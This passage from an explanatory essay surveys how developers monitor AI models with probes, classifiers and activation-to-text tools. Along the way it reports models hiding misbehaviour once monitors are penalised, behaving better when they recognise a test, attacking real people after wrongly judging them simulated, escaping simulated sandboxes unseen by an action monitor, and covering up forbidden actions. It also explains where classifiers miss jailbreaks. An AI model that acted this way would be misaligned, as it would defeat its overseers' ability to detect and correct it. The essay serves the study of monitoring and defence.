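In both cases, penalising a sign of misbehaviour makes the sign rarer, either because the model misbehaves less or because it learns to misbehave without showing the sign. Which happens depends on which is easier to learn and on what else the training rewards. In Google's run, shortcuts that the grader missed presumably still earned good grades, just as undetected lies earned the most points in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

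Written reasoning can also become less informative even when nobody penalises it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's models get better at reasoning without writing anything down as their underlying ability to predict text improves. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

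### When a model recognises a test

Readings can also shift because a model realizes that someone is testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

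A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it, so the 96% figure alone doesn't show that the test results are wrong. But the error could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases in which it suspects a test and in 20% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases but only 10% of ordinary ones, it will misbehave in about 1.8% of tests and 18% of ordinary use. Even if a probe read every case correctly, the developer would still underestimate the rate of misbehavior in ordinary use by a factor of ten.

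Measuring the size of this effect requires varying how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The study was a few days' work on one environment, and real tests are rarely labelled so plainly. Still, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would be enough to make an unsafe model look fairly safe.

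Anthropic looked for test recognition inside Mythos 5.2 in an automated audit. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each conversation, and a judge model scored whether the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice Mythos made. The judge found this link in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

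A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse, because it thinks nothing is real. During an AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. A high reading for "this is a test" would therefore be a poor reason to dismiss bad behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count such behaviour as important evidence.

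Test recognition could also make the probe unreliable. If the deceptive examples in its training data are contrived scenarios and the honest ones are ordinary conversations, the probe may partly learn to detect contrived scenarios. It would then do well on other contrived tests but badly on lies in everyday use. Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar confusion with character prompts. As in that case, the remedy is to include honest replies in contrived scenarios and lies in ordinary conversations as well.

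### Protecting the readings

The simplest protection is to keep the monitor out of training, so that no reward depends on its readings. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to monitor written reasoning potentially fragile and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Google cites its accidental run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

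Some selection will happen anyway. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best honesty score. If honesty and error vary equally between versions, as in the first example, the released model will score about 2.6 above average, and 1.3 of that will be error. Developers who change the training data whenever a monitor raises an alarm, and stop when the alarms stop, do something similar. Such selection exerts far less pressure than reinforcement learning, which can test an enormous number of replies against the monitor, but the developer should still expect the chosen model's score to overstate its honesty.

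Keeping the monitor out of training can also do harm if the rest of the training rewards deception. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the simulated reviewers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, so a developer without a detector would have trained the model to lie. With a very good detector, the models became mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave conclude that training with a detector can be worthwhile if the detector catches more than 90% of lies, the model learns from fixed examples, and a strong penalty keeps the model close to a trusted original. They also want developers to keep other monitors out of training and use them to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

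Such a held-out monitor is useful because its errors can differ from those of the monitor used in training. Suppose training raises the first probe's score by 4, with 2 points from increased honesty and 2 from probe error. A second probe with independent errors would rise by only 2, so the gap between the probes would equal the full error. If the probes' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would rise by 3, and the gap would show only half the error.

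The same applies to combining several probes into one score. With four probes whose errors are independent, honesty would account for 80% of the gain from selection, up from 50% with one probe. If the errors had correlations of 0.5, honesty would account for only 62%, and adding more probes could never raise this above 67%. Probes trained on the same data probably share many errors, since many probes confuse truth with obedience. A developer would gain more from monitoring something else, such as the agent's actions.

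But even very different monitors can weaken together. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning, that many of the properties they track are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Even with its safeguards switched off, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Text and action monitors miss different things, but greater ability could help a model get past both.

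Developers can also refit a monitor after training, using new examples from the changed model. Cundy and Gleave's results give some reason to think this would work. Training had rewarded the deceptive model in their table for scoring below the detector's threshold. Almost all of its replies did, but mostly not by much, and many still scored much higher than truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

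Refitting requires labelled lies from the new model, which are hard to get if the model lies well. Cundy and Gleave could label theirs by checking whether each reply contradicted the context, and they trained their detector on about 3,000 labelled conversations. Refitting also requires enough honest replies to estimate the false-alarm rate. They set their threshold on roughly 300 examples, but by the rule of three, even if 300 honest replies produced no false alarms, the true rate could be up to 1%. If the refitted probe is then used in the reward, training will again select for replies that exploit the probe's errors.

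## How do developers use low-dimensional signals to monitor models now?

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published detailed accounts of probes for their commercial models. These probes detect when a user wants dangerous help, rather than whether the model has dangerous aims. Detecting dangerous requests is easier than detecting deception, because experts can label examples of them and training doesn't reward the model for hiding how it represents them.

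*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect prompts whose answers would help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt, and the findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and also monitors the model's replies as it writes them. Unlike activation capping, which edits activations, both systems only read them to help decide whether an exchange may continue.

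Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every exchange with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. A probe is over 10,000 times cheaper than the second model because it reuses activations that the original model has already computed. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a linear probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

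Each probe produces a single score but computes it from a lot of information. The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' example weighs about 188,000 numbers for each token. When they tested a similar probe on Claude Sonnet 4, it let through about 1.4% of attacks if it read every layer, and more if it read fewer. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it isn't linear.

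### A harmful request in a million tokens

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several large codebases, and an attacker can put a short harmful request anywhere in the prompt. A probe gives a reading for each token, so its designers have to choose how to combine up to about a million readings into one score.

Suppose that in a million-token prompt, 100 harmful tokens have readings of 10 and the other 999,900 tokens have readings of −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest reading instead gives 10, which is easy to detect. But if each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a reading of 10, about 63% of harmless prompts of this length will contain at least one such reading.

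A compromise is to average the readings within each short run of tokens and take the highest average. With runs of ten, one accidental reading of 10 among nine readings of −1 gives an average of only 0.1, while ten harmful tokens that each read 10 give an average of 10. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected works roughly like this, but it learns how much weight to give each token in a run.

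The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor that reads the prompt. The figures are error rates in per cent.

| | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary requests with very long inputs | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
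| Harmless questions about security | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Harmless conversations about security | 8.20 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Requests in very long inputs | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

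On long inputs, the averaging probe missed nearly every attack. A probe from earlier research that learns how much weight to give each token, but still averages over the whole prompt, missed 88%. A probe that used the highest readings missed none, but raised false alarms on 44% of ordinary long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a full language model and a smaller version of Flash, missed 55% of the long attacks.

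Kramár and colleagues trained the selected probe only on short prompts. Its better way of combining readings achieved much the same result as training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts, which also solved the problem but took 22 times as much compute.

Overall, the selected probe and Flash had similar weighted error rates, 2.64% and 2.04%, on a measure that counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. But they differed widely on some types of attack. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. The Gemini results support this for known jailbreaks, where the probe missed fewer attacks than Flash did. But when requests were rewritten as stories, the probe missed twice as many as Flash.

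Cunningham and colleagues faced a related problem. Their probe has to score a reply before the model finishes it, but their training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout that paragraph. They therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe predicted the highest probability of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token wouldn't get an exchange flagged. They cut the exchanges in this analysis to 20,000 tokens, so the error rates may not apply to million-token prompts.

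### A cheap screen and a costly reviewer

Even a small rate of false alarms is a serious problem when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and a probe flags 90% of these and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the developer blocked every flagged exchange, more than 99% of the blocked exchanges would be harmless.

The usual solution is to send flagged exchanges to a more expensive reviewer, often a language model. Suppose the reviewer confirms 95% of the harmful exchanges it sees and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones:

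| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | about 86 | about 100 |

Now nearly half of the exchanges the reviewer confirms are harmful, and it has read only about one exchange in a thousand. Reading them all, it would have caught 95 harmful exchanges instead of 86, but it would also have wrongly confirmed about 100,000 harmless ones. In this example, the combination costs less to run and is far more precise than the reviewer alone.

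The calculation depends on how often the reviewer makes mistakes on exchanges that have already fooled the probe. If both tend to mistake chemistry homework for weapons research, the reviewer might wrongly confirm 20% of the flagged exchanges instead of 1%, which would leave 2,000 false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the two classifiers cost more to run.

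The reviewer can't catch the ten harmful exchanges that the probe missed. A developer can lower the probe's threshold so that it misses fewer, because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the user. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, so the reviewer cleared more than 99 of every 100 it received.

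Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs. They paid people to look for attacks, and counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if, for more than five of eight dangerous questions, it got an answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
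| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers. The evidence for better security is much weaker than the evidence for lower cost. If the final system were as vulnerable as the one in the top row, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and payments also changed between tests. No paid tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the system in the third row, but experts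 outside the programme did.

Some safeguards fire on far more exchanges than this one. In June 2026, the commentator thezvi estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5's safeguards fired on around 5% of an ordinary user's queries. The safeguards covered hacking, biology and work on frontier models, and flagged queries went to the less capable Claude Opus. The 5% figure is a rough impression, and the safeguards may not use probes. But a developer can tolerate more false alarms if the user still gets an answer from another model.

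### Where to look and what it means

In these systems, a single number determines which exchanges to examine, and a much more complex overseer interprets them. The probe can't distinguish a chemistry student from someone making a weapon reliably enough to be used alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. But it can rule out most of the traffic, which would otherwise account for nearly all the computation.

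The reviewer is also less complex than the model it oversees. Anthropic built it from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model is enough because the reviewer has to answer only one question about each exchange. This fits the earlier point that Ashby's bound depends on the responses an overseer needs.

The probe does more than choose what to review, though. For the 94.5% of exchanges that Anthropic's probe doesn't escalate, its reading is final. For the others, the system combines both scores:

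$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives a score of 2 (probably harmful) and the classifier gives −4 (very probably harmless), the combined score is −0.7. The classifier can therefore override the probe, but only when the classifier is highly confident.

Kramár and colleagues tested a design that relies on the probe even more. It allows prompts with very low readings, flags those with very high ones, and sends only those in between to a language model. Referring 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true order could differ. Another version did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

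These methods work because the developer knows what to look for. Developers can't train a probe on examples of a problem nobody has thought of, and a reviewer who sees only what the probe flags probably won't find that problem either.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable components and working out how these interact to produce behaviour. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is proving more tractable. The team doesn't yet consider the translation tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

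One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so overseers who read only text may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Another reason is that Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such incidents, Anthropic needs evidence of what a model was representing when it acted.

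Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI go well.

Neither team has concluded that a few variables are enough. Both have put aside the most detailed description of a model, but Anthropic's new tools still give much richer readings than a probe does. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also reports large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

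### Translating activations into text

Several kinds of signal fall between a single score and a written description. Sparse autoencoders give a long list of feature readings, and developers can use individual features as probes. But Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret. They shortened the list by averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation before looking for features.

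In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest token-by-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature for the averaged turn concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Averaging lost some detail. The averaged features identified which of ten turns they came from with 74% accuracy, compared with 95% for the token-by-token features.

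Developers can also use the Jacobian lens, which turns a layer's activations into a readout of the concepts the model is representing. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another, and the lens averages many of them into one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. This version recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, although it is still one linear map per layer.

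A *natural language autoencoder* goes further and writes a description in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a few paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to work out the original activation. If **h** is the original and **ĥ** the reconstruction, the verbaliser's reward is

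$$-\lVert \mathbf h-\hat{\mathbf h}\rVert^2,$$

so it earns more for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer. Nobody has to supply the correct description of an activation, which is fortunate, because nobody knows it.

Developers first train both copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation. Without this step, the verbaliser writes nonsense. The reconstructions capture about 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this initial training, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

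This is a higher-dimensional reading than a probe's because a description can vary in many more ways than a single score. A score recorded to three digits can take about 1,000 values, or ten bits. If each token of a 200-token description carried two bits, the description would carry 400. A description can also include something nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed that it was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Probably nobody would have built a probe for this in advance.

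The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that carried information in, for example, the order of the paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

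The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affects behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description that mentioned the reward, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Steering along the difference between these activations made the model give odd numbers more often than steering along a random direction did. In a similar test with a rhyming poem, an edited description changed the rhyme only about half the time.

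The verbaliser often makes things up. Given a text about Korean historical records, it might name a king the text never mentions. Its claims about broad themes are more reliable than those about details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about the model's reasoning.

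To monitor a model with these descriptions, an overseer has to reduce them to a decision again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested without writing that it did. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one, and asked another language model whether any of the descriptions showed awareness of a test. Like a probe, this method gives a single yes-or-no answer, but the overseer can choose the question after the descriptions are generated. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method found such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, in which the model never mentioned being tested, and in under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

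The other obstacle is the amount of compute the method needs. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so the 50 descriptions for one transcript would come to 15,000 tokens at 300 tokens each. Anthropic said in May that this made the method impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training. Running it only on exchanges that a probe had already flagged would take much less compute, but would again miss whatever the probe missed.

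Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated auditors without access to the training data identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts when they could read the descriptions, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.
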